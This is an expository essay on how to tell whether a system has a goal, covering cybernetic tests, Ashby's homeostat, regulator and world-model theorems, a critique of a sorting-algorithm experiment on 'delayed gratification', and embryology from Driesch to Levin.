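1. Guess which variable the system keeps steady.
2. Work out how far a gentle disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess is wrong.
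4. If the variable moves much less, find the action that opposes the disturbance. Then check that the system senses the variable, for example by blocking the sense and seeing whether control stops.

Powers demonstrated the idea with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds one end and keeps the knot above a mark on the table while the experimenter moves the other end around. The knot's position stays nearly constant, although an onlooker may think the first person is mirroring the experimenter's hand. If a pull would move the knot 10 centimetres without the person's response but moves it only 1, the ratio of the two distances is 1 + *G* = 10, so the loop gain *G* is 9.

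Unlike Lee and McShea's measures, Powers's test can rule out wrong guesses about a system's goal, though it may not identify a single right one. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* mentions a driver on a winding lane who turns the wheel constantly but keeps the distance to the verge almost the same. The driver might be controlling that distance or the distance to the middle of the lane, and an experimenter would need a stretch where the lane widens to tell which. The test also depends on disturbance, because an undisturbed variable stays steady whether or not anything controls it.

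### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built a machine in the 1940s that could change its own way of responding. The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected all the others. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives its equation of motion. In simplified form, the acceleration of magnet *i* is

*a*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + *a*ᵢ₃*x*₃ + *a*ᵢ₄*x*₄ − *v*ᵢ,

where the *x*'s are the magnets' distances from the centre, the *a*'s are adjustable weights and *v*ᵢ is the magnet's own speed, which acts as friction. With some weights, the magnets return to the centre after a push, and with others they run away.

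A second feedback loop adjusts the weights. According to Strix Research, each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose values Ashby's design took from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch moved only when a magnet strayed past a critical limit, and it stopped once the magnets stayed within bounds. The second loop therefore only has to detect that something is wrong, not what is wrong or how to fix it. Ashby called this ability to regain stability "ultrastability".

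One of Ashby's examples, quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web, is a homeostat used as an aeroplane's autopilot. If its first response is wrong, it makes a tilt worse until the deviation is large enough to change its settings. Once it reaches a suitable setting, it levels the plane and then corrects later disturbances in the ordinary way.

Ashby's 1952 book *Design for a Brain* applies the idea to animals. An experimenter named Marina detached two muscles of a monkey's eye and reattached them in crossed positions, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Roger Sperry crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The animal's movements were badly uncoordinated at first but became essentially normal. Ashby argued that, for the cerebral cortex, a crossed muscle is no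 different from a lever that suddenly needs pushing instead of pulling. His explanation was only an outline, and he admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of suitable switches in the nervous system.

Ashby also showed how to change such a system's goal without altering its main mechanism. Suppose the system changes its settings whenever an incoming signal leaves the range from 0 to 10. If the signal is 5*a* − 20, where *a* is some outside quantity, the system will settle only when *a* stays between 4 and 6. A small change to the sensor that makes the signal 5*a* + 5 shifts this range to between −1 and 1, which moves the goal from 5 to 0.

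A simple version on the grid has five settings. With setting *r*, the mover goes to row *r*, then along that row towards column 5, and stops when it can go no further. If it stops anywhere except T, it draws a new setting at random. It starts with setting 3 and gets stuck at (2,3), like the downhill and feedback movers. Settings 2 and 4 leave it stuck, but settings 1 and 5 take it past the wall. It needs an average of 2.5 draws to get one of these. It then stops in a corner of column 5 and needs an average of five more draws to get setting 3, which takes it to T.

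Adding two wall squares, at (2,2) and (2,4), is enough to trap this mover. The wall then forms a pocket that opens only to the left. No setting includes a step to the left, so the mover will stay in the pocket however many times it draws.

Even when a good setting exists, the search may take too long. If a fraction *p* of the settings work, random draws take 1/*p* attempts on average. If just one of 390,625 combinations worked, a machine that tried one every second would need about four and a half days, far too long to keep Ashby's pilot from crashing. Adding switches does not help, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the machine can try them. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a homeostat in a robot and found that it took longer to settle with more units.

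### Planning with a model

A planner has a model of its surroundings, here a map that shows the wall, so it can work out the results of its steps before taking any. One method is to write 0 on T, 1 on every open square next to it, 2 on every unnumbered open square next to those, and so on. S gets 8, and the planner reaches T in eight steps by always moving to a neighbouring square with a lower number. It can do the same with the pocket in place, because (2,3) then gets 9 and the planner never enters it.

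The map explains how a future target can influence the planner now. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) points out that when people look for their car keys, past experience guides the search, and the future event plays no part in it.

Once the planner has numbered the squares, it moves just as the downhill mover does, but its numbers are better because they take account of the wall. Someone who watched only this journey could not tell whether the mover had worked out the numbers itself or was following numbers somebody else had painted on the floor. To find out, an experimenter could block (3,5) to close the route along row 5. A mover following painted numbers along that route would get stuck at (2,5), while a planner with an updated map would go back and use row 1.

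An inaccurate map is a problem only if the planner cannot correct it. If the map shows no wall, but the planner marks each wall square it bumps into and then plans again, it still gets to T in eight or ten steps, depending on which way it turns when two routes look equally short. If it cannot record the wall, it will keep choosing the same blocked route. Planning also becomes impractical when there are too many possibilities to search. The grid has only 22 open squares, but a problem with 100 independent on-off features has about 10³⁰ possible states.

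### What success shows about a system's insides

In these examples, we know the mechanism and work out what it can do. Someone who applies the blocked-route test works in the other direction and tries to infer the mechanism from the performance. Several theorems address this problem, but each depends on particular assumptions.

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of different responses a regulator needs. It assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the regulator always gives the same response. With twelve disturbances and three responses, the regulator must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, so there will be at least four outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A regulator that keeps the outcome constant therefore needs as many responses as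 disturbances. It also needs enough information to choose between them. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* mentions a railway signalman in fog, who lacks the information, and a ship with a stuck rudder, which lacks the responses.

The law does not require the regulator to represent anything, and its assumption often fails for obstacles. A mover that sensed nothing and always went up two squares, along row 5 and down again would reach T whenever those squares were open. It would do so with any of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible arrangements of wall in the other 16 squares. Passing many blocked-route tests is therefore poor evidence of a goal if one fixed path would pass them all.

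Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem has a more ambitious conclusion, that the simplest of the best regulators responds to each state of the system according to a fixed rule. They call this rule a model of the system. The theorem assumes that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and that the best regulator is one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, with different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by favouring one response, so it would not be the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Conant and Ashby concede that needlessly complex regulators can be just as successful without being models.

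A fixed rule is a weak kind of model, because it may prescribe the same response to every state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) offer a broader theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call something a good regulator if, from suitable starting states, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states indefinitely. They prove that an observer can interpret every such regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs can be trivial. For example, a doorstop holding a door open counts as having one unchanging belief, that the door is in an acceptable state. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the goal and the interpretation, so their theorem cannot show that a system has a goal of its own.

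The internal model principle, from control theory, concerns controllers that eliminate error completely. Suppose the heater's output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. The output can stop changing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies exactly the 10 degrees that the cold night takes away, so the controller has stored a copy of the disturbance. In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved that, in linear systems, a controller that still removes the error after someone alters the system it controls must contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) explains that the standard setting also assumes that the controller cannot influence the source of the disturbance.

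Some such condition is necessary because a device whose output is always zero has no error even though it contains no model. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, replaces the requirement about altered systems with a condition that the output must react to sudden changes in the input. He applies this to how *E. coli* adapts to a constant level of a chemical. In a standard model of this process, the total number of receptors changes at a rate equal to the error, so this number acts as a running total of past errors.

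The "model" in these cases may be a single stored number. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) notes that a part that can hold any constant value needs no calibration, but that an exact replica of a more complicated signal is unrealistic.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result closer to what the blocked-route test requires. They consider an agent that makes one decision. The decision does not affect the environment, but the best decision depends on it. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The changes include every way of altering a variable without regard to the others, and every random mixture of such changes. If the agent always decides almost as well as possible, then in almost all such problems its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects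 its success. The model's errors shrink as the agent's decisions improve. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

In the proof, an experimenter mixes two changes to the environment in varying proportions and notes the proportion at which the agent switches from one decision to another. The two decisions are equally good at that proportion, which gives an equation for an unknown probability. With enough mixtures, the experimenter can work out the whole causal model.

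In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules must stay the same. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives its action for each goal and history. Its chance of achieving any goal with up to *n* successive steps must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an experimenter can estimate it from the policy with an error of at most

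√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The experimenter offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals and infers from its first action which goal is more likely to succeed. For an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and a perfect agent (*δ* = 0), the limit is 0.71 when the horizon *n* is 2, which is useless, but 0.07 when *n* = 101. An agent with *δ* = 0.5 would still give a limit of 0.1 when *n* = 101.

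Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. Myopic agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes, are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

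Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent is not told which task or environment it faces, so any information about the world must be in its memory. None of these theorems shows that an agent uses its model to plan, and Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model.

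### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that illustrates this limitation. It stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, it looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could pass a conversational test of that length, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. The psychologist Allen Newell, quoted in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, said that one could treat the mind as "one big monster response function" from everything a creature has experienced to what it does next. Block's objection is that two systems could share a response function but produce their responses in very different ways.

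A lookup table for the grid would be quite practical. Apart from S and T, there are 23 squares, each either open or wall, which gives 2²³ = 8,388,608 possible arrangements. A programmer could run a planner on each arrangement in advance and store the routes. A mover with this table would get round any wall that can be got round, including the pocket, and so pass every blocked-route test on the list without working anything out on the way. But if a wall changed during the journey, the table would have no entry for the new situation.

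Whether such a table escapes the theorems depends mainly on how long its list is.

| Result | Does a lookup table escape it? |
|---|---|
| Law of requisite variety | No. The table needs enough different entries, like any other regulator. |
| Good regulator theorem | No. A table with one response for each state is exactly what the theorem calls a model. |
| Internal model principle | Yes, if it covers only a finite list of cases. The theorem requires the error to vanish over unlimited time, even in altered systems. |
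| Richens and Everitt | Yes, if the list omits enough changes to the environment. No, if the table does well under all of them. |
| Richens and colleagues | Yes, if it serves a single goal, as the grid table does, or only immediate goals. No, if it covers all the longer goals that the theorem requires. |

When the theorems apply to a lookup table, an experimenter could extract a causal model or a map of the environment from its entries. The entries contain this information because whoever filled them in needed it. The theorems show that broad competence requires information about the world, which does not refute Block's point that a system can contain this information without reasoning with it.

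The two accounts of having a goal also differ on whether the mover with the table has one. If a goal is the ability to get round obstacles, the mover has the goal of reaching T, at least for the walls on its list. If a goal requires an inner state that represents the end and guides the choice of route, the planner had one when it filled in the table, but the mover may have none.

Such tables are unlikely in practice, mainly because they would be too large. A table for a ten-by-ten grid with a fixed start and target would need 2⁹⁸ entries, or about 3 × 10²⁹. A system that copes with many kinds of obstacle in a much larger world cannot have a separate entry for each one, so it must work out at least some of its responses or rely on rules that cover many cases.

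## An experiment on sorting programs with broken elements

A sorting program a few lines long can put a hundred numbers in order from any of about 10¹⁵⁸ possible arrangements, without storing a route for any of them. The sorted array therefore counts as a goal in the minimal sense, but it is less obvious whether such a program can get round an obstacle. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin tested this in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* by breaking some of the array's elements. They chose sorting because the code is too short and familiar to contain an undiscovered mechanism, as a living cell might. They concluded that their programs move away from the goal for a while to get round a broken element, which James's magnet cannot do.

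### Numbers as cells

In a conventional sorting program, one controller surveys the list and moves the numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin instead gave every number its own copy of a rule and ran all the copies in parallel. They call each number a cell and these programs "cell-view" versions. Their standard test used 100 cells with different values in random order, with 100 repeats. The smallest value belongs at the left. They adapted three well-known methods:

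- **Bubble sort.** A cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own value is larger.
- **Insertion sort.** A cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- **Selection sort.** Each cell has a target position, at first the far left. If the cell there has a larger value, the two trade places, however far apart they are. If it has a smaller value, the target shifts one place to the right.

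The obstacles were "frozen" cells, which did not start swaps. Other cells could still swap places with a movable frozen cell, but not with an immovable one. The rules contained no instructions for dealing with either kind.

With no frozen cells, all three cell-view programs sorted the array completely. Bubble and insertion sort needed about as many swaps as their conventional versions, and selection sort needed about 11 times as many.

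### How the experiment measured a retreat

The researchers tracked each run's sortedness, the percentage of cells in the correct order. A cell counts as out of order if its value is smaller than that of the cell on its left, so a randomly shuffled array scores about 50 per cent.

Sortedness sometimes falls during a run before it rises again. If it falls by *y* and then rises by *x*, the delayed gratification is

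(*x* − *y*) / *y*.

In the array 2 4 1 3, for example, only the 1 is smaller than its left neighbour, so sortedness is 75 per cent. Bubble sort can only swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2 1 4 3. Now the 1 and the 3 are both smaller than their left neighbours, so sortedness falls to 50 per cent. Two more swaps raise it to 100 per cent. Here *y* = 25 and *x* = 50, so the delayed gratification is 1.

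One figure legend in the paper gives the index as *x*/*y* instead. The formula with the subtraction fits the published values better, because an average *x*/*y* of 0.24 would mean that sorting typically recovered only a quarter of each loss in sortedness, even though the arrays ended up fully sorted.

| Frozen cells | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
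| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin recognise that temporary losses are weak evidence by themselves. A random walker also moves away from its destination at times, and sometimes still reaches it. They argue that if backtracking is a way of solving problems, it should increase when there are obstacles. Because the index rises with the number of frozen cells, they conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack "in a context-sensitive manner". They find this especially striking because the rules include no random choices and no step that checks whether a move has helped. They describe the cells as "purely open-loop with no feedback".

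That description is true of the array as a whole, since nothing in the program monitors how sorted it is, but it is less accurate for the individual cells. A bubble-sort cell compares its value with its neighbours' values, swaps if they are in the wrong order, and then compares again, forming a small closed loop that corrects local disorder. The distinction affects what the experiment can show about biology, because the paper's introduction describes embryo growth as closed-loop control and "not just open-loop emergence". If the sorting programs were open-loop, they would lack the feature they are supposed to model.

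The figures are weak evidence of a response to obstacles. Bubble sort scores 0.24 for delayed gratification with no frozen cells, about two thirds of its score with three. Insertion sort's score with no frozen cells is over 90 per cent of its score with three. Selection sort has the highest delayed gratification of the three algorithms, but its score has no clear relation to the number of frozen cells. The conventional versions of bubble and insertion sort show the same upward trend as the cell-view versions, so the trend does not depend on giving each number its own rule.

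The index also measures how much sortedness the array regains for each unit it loses, so it can rise even if the array doesn't backtrack more often or further. Even the small increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that broken cells cause more detours.

### Counting inversions instead

Sortedness compares only neighbouring cells. Computer scientists often measure disorder by counting inversions, which are pairs of cells in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The array 2 4 1 3 has three inversions: 2 before 1, 4 before 1, and 4 before 3. The first swap, of 4 and 1, removes an inversion but lowers sortedness, because it leaves two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order instead of one.

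| Array | Neighbouring pairs out of order | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

By the first measure, the program moves away from its goal and then recovers. By the second, it gets closer with every swap.

The same is true of every array under the bubble and insertion rules. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin do not make this argument, but it relies only on their rules. Suppose two neighbours *a* and *b* swap because *a* is on the left and *a* > *b*. Every other cell stays on the same side of both, so only the order of *a* and *b* changes, from wrong to right. Each swap therefore removes exactly one inversion.

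Frozen cells don't change this argument. A frozen cell that can't be moved prevents some swaps, and one that can be moved takes part only in swaps that a neighbour starts using the usual comparison. Neither kind can cause a swap that adds an inversion. With or without obstacles, these two programs never move further from a sorted array, as measured by inversions.

The argument also gives the average number of swaps the programs need. In a random arrangement, each pair has an even chance of being in the wrong order, so 100 cells have an average of 100 × 99 / 4 = 2,475 inversions. The published averages were 2,448.8 swaps for bubble sort and 2,482.8 for insertion sort, both within the normal variation for 100 runs. A swap between neighbours can remove at most one inversion, so these programs always take the shortest route possible for a program limited to such swaps.

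Programmers already use this property. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, recommends bubble sort for gradually sorting objects on a screen, because each swap leaves the array more ordered. A single cell may still take an indirect path. When bubble sort turns 3 2 1 into 1 2 3, it can begin by swapping the 3 and the 2, which moves the 2 out of the middle even though it will end up there.

Bubble and insertion sort reach the same end by different routes in the way a ball rolls downhill, because each swap reduces the number of inversions (pairs of elements in the wrong order). If no cells are frozen, they stop only when the array is sorted, since any other array contains at least one pair of neighbours that can swap.

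### Is any measure of distance the right one?

A defender of the experiment could reply that the number of inversions is just one more measure, and that a suitable measure can make any detour disappear. When Romeo walks round the wall, his straight-line distance from Juliet grows, but the distance left on his route steadily shrinks. If we measured everyone's distance in the second way, nobody who arrived by a sensible route would ever seem to make a detour.

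It therefore helps to settle on a measure of distance from the goal before adding the obstacle. A natural choice is the number of moves the system would need if nothing were in its way. On the grid with the wall, the planner, like Romeo, has to increase this distance to reach its target, while the downhill mover never increases it and gets stuck. For programs that swap neighbours, the distance is the number of inversions. Bubble and insertion sort never increase it, so by this standard they do not make detours.

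Selection sort is more complicated because its cells can trade places at any distance. As the paper describes the rule, a cell's target is never to its right, so every swap moves a smaller value left past a larger one and removes at least one inversion. But when any two cells can swap, the number of inversions doesn't measure the fewest swaps needed to finish sorting. A random arrangement of 100 cells needs only about 95 swaps on average, and each swap raises or lowers the number still needed by exactly one. Cell-view selection sort used 1,095.5 swaps, so about 500 of them must have moved the array further from its goal by this measure, even though no cells were frozen. These swaps look more like inefficiency than attempts to get around an obstacle.

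The paper illustrates a detour with a short array in which the 3 cannot move into the third position because the cell there is frozen, so it moves into the fourth. Sortedness falls, then recovers when the 5 and the 6 swap. One array that fits this description is 1 2 4 5 6 3, with the 4 frozen, which becomes 1 2 4 3 6 5 and then 1 2 4 3 5 6. The number of neighbouring pairs out of order rises from 1 to 2 and returns to 1, while the number of inversions falls from 3 to 2 to 1.

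This is still the paper's best example of a system varying its means. The frozen cell makes the 3 move somewhere it otherwise wouldn't have gone, and the move leaves the array more orderly. But selection sort already shifts a cell's target to the right when it meets a smaller value. Applying the same step to a frozen cell is enough to produce the detour, so it works more like a second reflex than a search for another route.

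### What happens at a broken cell

The final arrays give more direct evidence about obstacles than the temporary losses do. In bubble sort, an immovable cell divides the array into two parts, and no cell can cross between them. If the 3 in 5 4 3 2 1 is immovable, the program stops at 4 5 3 1 2, with two neighbouring pairs out of order. Each side is sorted, but the larger values are still on the left.

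If no cell ever gets past a frozen one, simple probability predicts how many neighbouring pairs will be out of order at the end. With one frozen cell in a random position among 100, the expected number is 1.90. The measured averages for bubble sort are very close to these predictions:

| Immovable cells | Bubble sort, predicted | Bubble sort, measured | Selection sort, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
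| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Bubble sort therefore fails the blocked-route test here, but this is weak evidence about whether the program has a goal, because a cell that can swap only with its neighbours has no way past a frozen one. Selection sort does better because its cells can jump over frozen cells. It has about one error for each frozen cell, as would be expected if all the other cells were in order and the frozen ones were in the wrong places.

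The ranking reverses when neighbours can move the frozen cells. Bubble sort then finished with averages of 0, 0.8 and 2.64 errors when one, two and three cells were frozen, compared with 2.24, 4.36 and 13.24 for selection sort. A single frozen cell of this kind cannot stop bubble sort, because its neighbours move it into place. The programs tolerate faults, and Zhang, Goldstein and Levin found that the cell-view versions finished with fewer errors than the conventional ones.

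The figure of 2.64 is hard to reconcile with the written rule, under which any neighbouring pair in the wrong order will swap unless both cells are frozen. Three frozen cells can form at most two neighbouring pairs, so the average could not exceed 2 if every run continued until no cell could move. Perhaps some runs stopped early, or the parallel copies interfered with one another. The inversion argument applies to the published rules, and only a check of the code could confirm that the program always followed them.

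Fault tolerance has a simpler explanation than a capacity to solve problems. In *A Randomised Approach to Distributed Sorting*, Olesker-Taylor (2025) analyses programs that repeatedly pick two positions at random and sort their contents. He assumes that each attempted sort succeeds with probability at least *p* and otherwise does nothing. Such faults multiply his bounds on the running time by 1/*p*, so if half the attempts fail, sorting takes about twice as long. The program still finishes because a failed step never puts a pair back in the wrong order. By contrast, a program that sorts sections separately and then merges them can carry an error in one section into later stages.

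His result covers steps that sometimes fail, but a frozen cell is permanently broken. If *p* is zero for a swap that the program needs, waiting longer will not help. This fits the experiment, in which the array gets sorted if working neighbours can make the swaps that a broken cell can't, and otherwise stays partly unsorted.

### Cells that cluster by rule

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin also mixed cells with different rules in the same array. No cell could detect which rule another followed, but cells with the same rule tended to cluster during sorting. The proportion of neighbouring cells that shared a rule began at about 0.5, as random assignment would produce, and peaked at 0.72 for a mixture of bubble and selection sort. It then returned to 0.5, because the final order depends only on the cells' values.

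The peak was 0.69 for selection with insertion sort and 0.65 for bubble with insertion sort. For comparison, the researchers ran arrays in which the two types of cell had different labels but identical rules. The peaks in these arrays ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, so part of each peak reflects chance variation during a run.

The researchers suspected that cells with a more efficient rule reach their part of the array first and form a group there until the others arrive. To test this, they used ten values, with ten cells for each. Cells with equal values can finish in any order, so sorting need not break up the clusters. Clustering lasted to the end when selection sort was mixed with bubble sort (a final value of 0.65) or insertion sort (0.70). It did not last in mixtures of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally efficient. They accept that differences in speed may explain the pattern.

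Elsewhere in the paper they go further, writing that the cells act as though they have a strong affinity for one another, and that clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value" such as 0.69. A stable average is not enough to show this. To test whether the array regulates clustering, an experimenter could scatter a cluster halfway through a run, without changing how well sorted the array is, and see whether clustering returns to the same level. The published experiments did not include such a disturbance.

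In another test, the two types of cell in an array sorted in opposite directions. Arrays that mixed bubble-sort cells sorting in increasing order with insertion-sort cells sorting in decreasing order settled at 73.73 per cent sortedness, while the other two combinations ended near 40 per cent. These values were also stable, but they look more like a balance between two opposing rules than a goal of the whole array.

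### Replications, critics and a better test

There seems to be no published replication of the delayed gratification results. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025), an online notebook, reproduces the general behaviour with 20 numbers. It skips about 15 per cent of the comparisons at random, and the array still becomes orderly. But it does not measure delayed gratification or test frozen cells separately. Its mixed arrays attach each rule to a position instead of a number, so they cannot show cells with the same rule moving together. An interactive webpage, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, lets visitors watch a version of the experiment.

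There is also little published criticism. The forum user vladiim relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* Hall argues that once each number follows its own rule, the experiment studies many interacting agents rather than the original algorithm, and researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns, as in John Conway's *Game of Life* (1970). This is a reasonable complaint about the novelty of the clustering, but it matters less for delayed gratification, which the conventional programs also show.

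Zhang, Goldstein and Levin acknowledge that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. They argue that such behaviour is still hard to foresee, and that ideas from the study of behaviour may predict it better than the mechanism does. For bubble and insertion sort, however, counting inversions predicts the number of swaps, and the same simple rules predict where bubble sort will get stuck. Describing the programs as willing to postpone a reward adds nothing to these predictions.

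The code is public, so a better test would take little work. Researchers could record every swap and run the program twice from each starting array, once with frozen cells and once without. They should report movable and immovable cells separately, since the paper does not specify which kind was used to measure delayed gratification. They could then measure the size of each retreat by sortedness, by inversions and by the number of swaps the unobstructed program would still need.

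They would also need a better comparison than a random walker. Three immovable cells can divide a bubble-sort array into four shorter arrays that sort independently, and delayed gratification may be higher in shorter arrays. Running arrays of those lengths with no frozen cells would show whether this explains the trend. Another control could make the permitted swaps in random order to test how much the index depends on timing.

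For bubble and insertion sort, a rise in inversions would mean that the code does not follow the published rules. Selection sort is the more interesting case because its cells can pass a frozen one. If its extra retreats occurred mainly near frozen cells, and preventing them left the array less sorted at the end, that would be evidence that the program gets round obstacles by first moving away from its goal. If the retreats were just as common elsewhere, or made no difference to the result, the apparent detours would be a by-product of how the program sorts any array.

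## Embryos and regeneration: explanation by goals or by local rules

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin meant their sorting programs as a model of embryos, whose cells build a complicated body without any one cell directing them. Embryos overcome much more serious obstacles than a frozen number. Since the 1890s, biologists have disagreed about whether this ability shows that an embryo has a goal, or only that its cells follow suitable local rules.

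### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. The surviving cell developed into roughly half an embryo, and Roux concluded that each cell carries out its own share of the plan. In 1891 Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos in sea water until the cells separated. He expected half-larvae, but many of the separated cells grew into complete larvae, smaller than usual. He later also got complete larvae from single cells of four-cell embryos.

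The two men's results differed partly because they created the obstacle in different ways. Roux had left the dead cell attached. In 1895 the American biologist T. H. Morgan killed one cell of a frog embryo and then turned the egg upside down, and the surviving cell could form a whole embryo. Embryos of the same species can therefore pass or fail a blocked-route test depending on how the experimenter blocks the route.

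Driesch argued that a cell's fate depends on the size of the whole (*s*), the cell's position in it (*l*) and a constant factor (*E*). He thought that *E* could not be a machine, because a machine cut in two does not become two smaller working machines. He concluded that *E* was a non-physical agent, which he called "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. Theories that explain life by something beyond physics are known as vitalism. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) mention Driesch among the vitalists and note that philosophers now regard entities like entelechy with suspicion.

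Driesch's argument assumes that a machine's parts have fixed places. A chemical gradient has no such parts, and it can survive being cut. The British biologist Lewis Wolpert posed the problem in the 1960s as how a row of identical cells could form a French flag, with equal blue, white and red stripes, whatever the length of the row. Suppose the cells at the left end keep a chemical at a concentration of 9, the cells at the right end remove it, and it diffuses in between. In a row of length *L*, the concentration at distance *x* from the left settles at

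*c*(*x*) = 9(1 − *x*/*L*).

If cells turn blue where the concentration is above 6, red where it is below 3 and white in between, the boundaries fall at *L*/3 and 2*L*/3. If the row is then cut in half, and one end of each piece again produces the chemical while the other removes it, each piece forms three equal stripes, half as wide as before. The ratio *x*/*L* combines Driesch's position and size, and diffusion and two thresholds account for the rest, without any cell containing a plan of the flag or a measurement of the row.

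The same rule predicts when this kind of recovery, which embryologists call regulation, will fail. If the left half keeps its source but its cut end does not start to remove the chemical, the concentration rises to 9 everywhere and the whole piece turns blue. Regulation in sea urchins can fail in a similar way. Their first two cell divisions run from pole to pole, so each of the first four cells gets some material from both ends of the egg. In the 1930s the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius cut embryos across the middle instead, and the upper halves typically became hollow balls of cells with no gut. A shortage of material from the lower pole explains this failure, whereas a non-physical agent that aims at a complete larva would have no obvious reason to succeed after one cut and fail after the other.

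McShea and Babcock use gradients to argue that biologists don't have to choose between explaining an embryo by its smallest parts and explaining it by something non-physical. In an early fruit fly embryo, molecules secreted by the embryo's own cells form gradients along its whole length, and these determine where the head and body segments form. A gradient is purely physical, but it gives each cell information about its position that the cell's genes alone could not supply. Because the gradient is outside the cell but inside the embryo, McShea and Babcock think it makes no sense to ask whether the guidance is internal or external without saying to what. Driesch was right that a cell's fate depends on the whole embryo, but explaining this doesn't require an entelechy. McShea and Babcock's argument leaves open whether an embryo has a goal in any interesting sense, since they also ascribe a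 small degree of goal-directedness to a ball rolling in a bowl.

### What normal development hides

Michael Levin defends a version of Driesch's claim without the vitalism. As with Romeo and the filings, Levin thinks that only a perturbation can show whether embryos repeat fixed steps or reach the same form by whatever steps are needed. For example, an early human embryo that splits in two can produce two normal babies, and a salamander whose leg is cut off at any level regrows the missing part and then stops. In *Darwin’s agential materials*, Levin (2023) writes that the default course of development "obscures the ability of living tissue to handle novelty". Because frog eggs nearly always produce frogs, an observer may assume that the genome specifies a frog and nothing more.

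Levin also argues that a stored target would make anatomy easier to change. Genes specify proteins, and anatomy results from the interactions of huge numbers of cells, so it is usually impossible to work backwards from a desired anatomy to the genes that would produce it. He compares this with Conway's *Game of Life*, in which some patterns glide across a grid, but it is hard to work out how to change the rules so that they glide at a different angle. If tissues correct deviations from a stored target form, evolution or a doctor could change the target and leave the details to the cells.

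The difficulty is real, but it shows only that a stored target would be a convenient explanation, not that tissues have one. Levin's favourite example is an embryo made half of frog cells and half of axolotl cells. Young axolotls have forelegs and young tadpoles do not. Nobody can predict from the two genomes whether the mixed embryo would have legs, and nobody has derived the answer from a theory of stored targets either.

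Perturbation can also make it harder to say what the default is. In a frog embryo, skin cells form a passive outer layer. When researchers remove these cells and let them clump together, they form "xenobots", small balls that swim about and push loose cells into piles, which become new xenobots. Levin infers that a cell's default behaviour is not obvious, since its neighbours normally influence it all the time. By James's standard, though, this result counts against saying that skin cells have the goal of building a frog, because in new conditions they reach a different end, as the filings do. If anything has that goal, it is the whole embryo.

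### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, so that tadpoles grew with deformed or misplaced jaws, gill arches and other facial structures. They tracked landmarks on the tadpoles' heads for several months. The jaws and gill arches became more normal in shape and position, and misplaced structures moved along paths that differed significantly from the usual ones.

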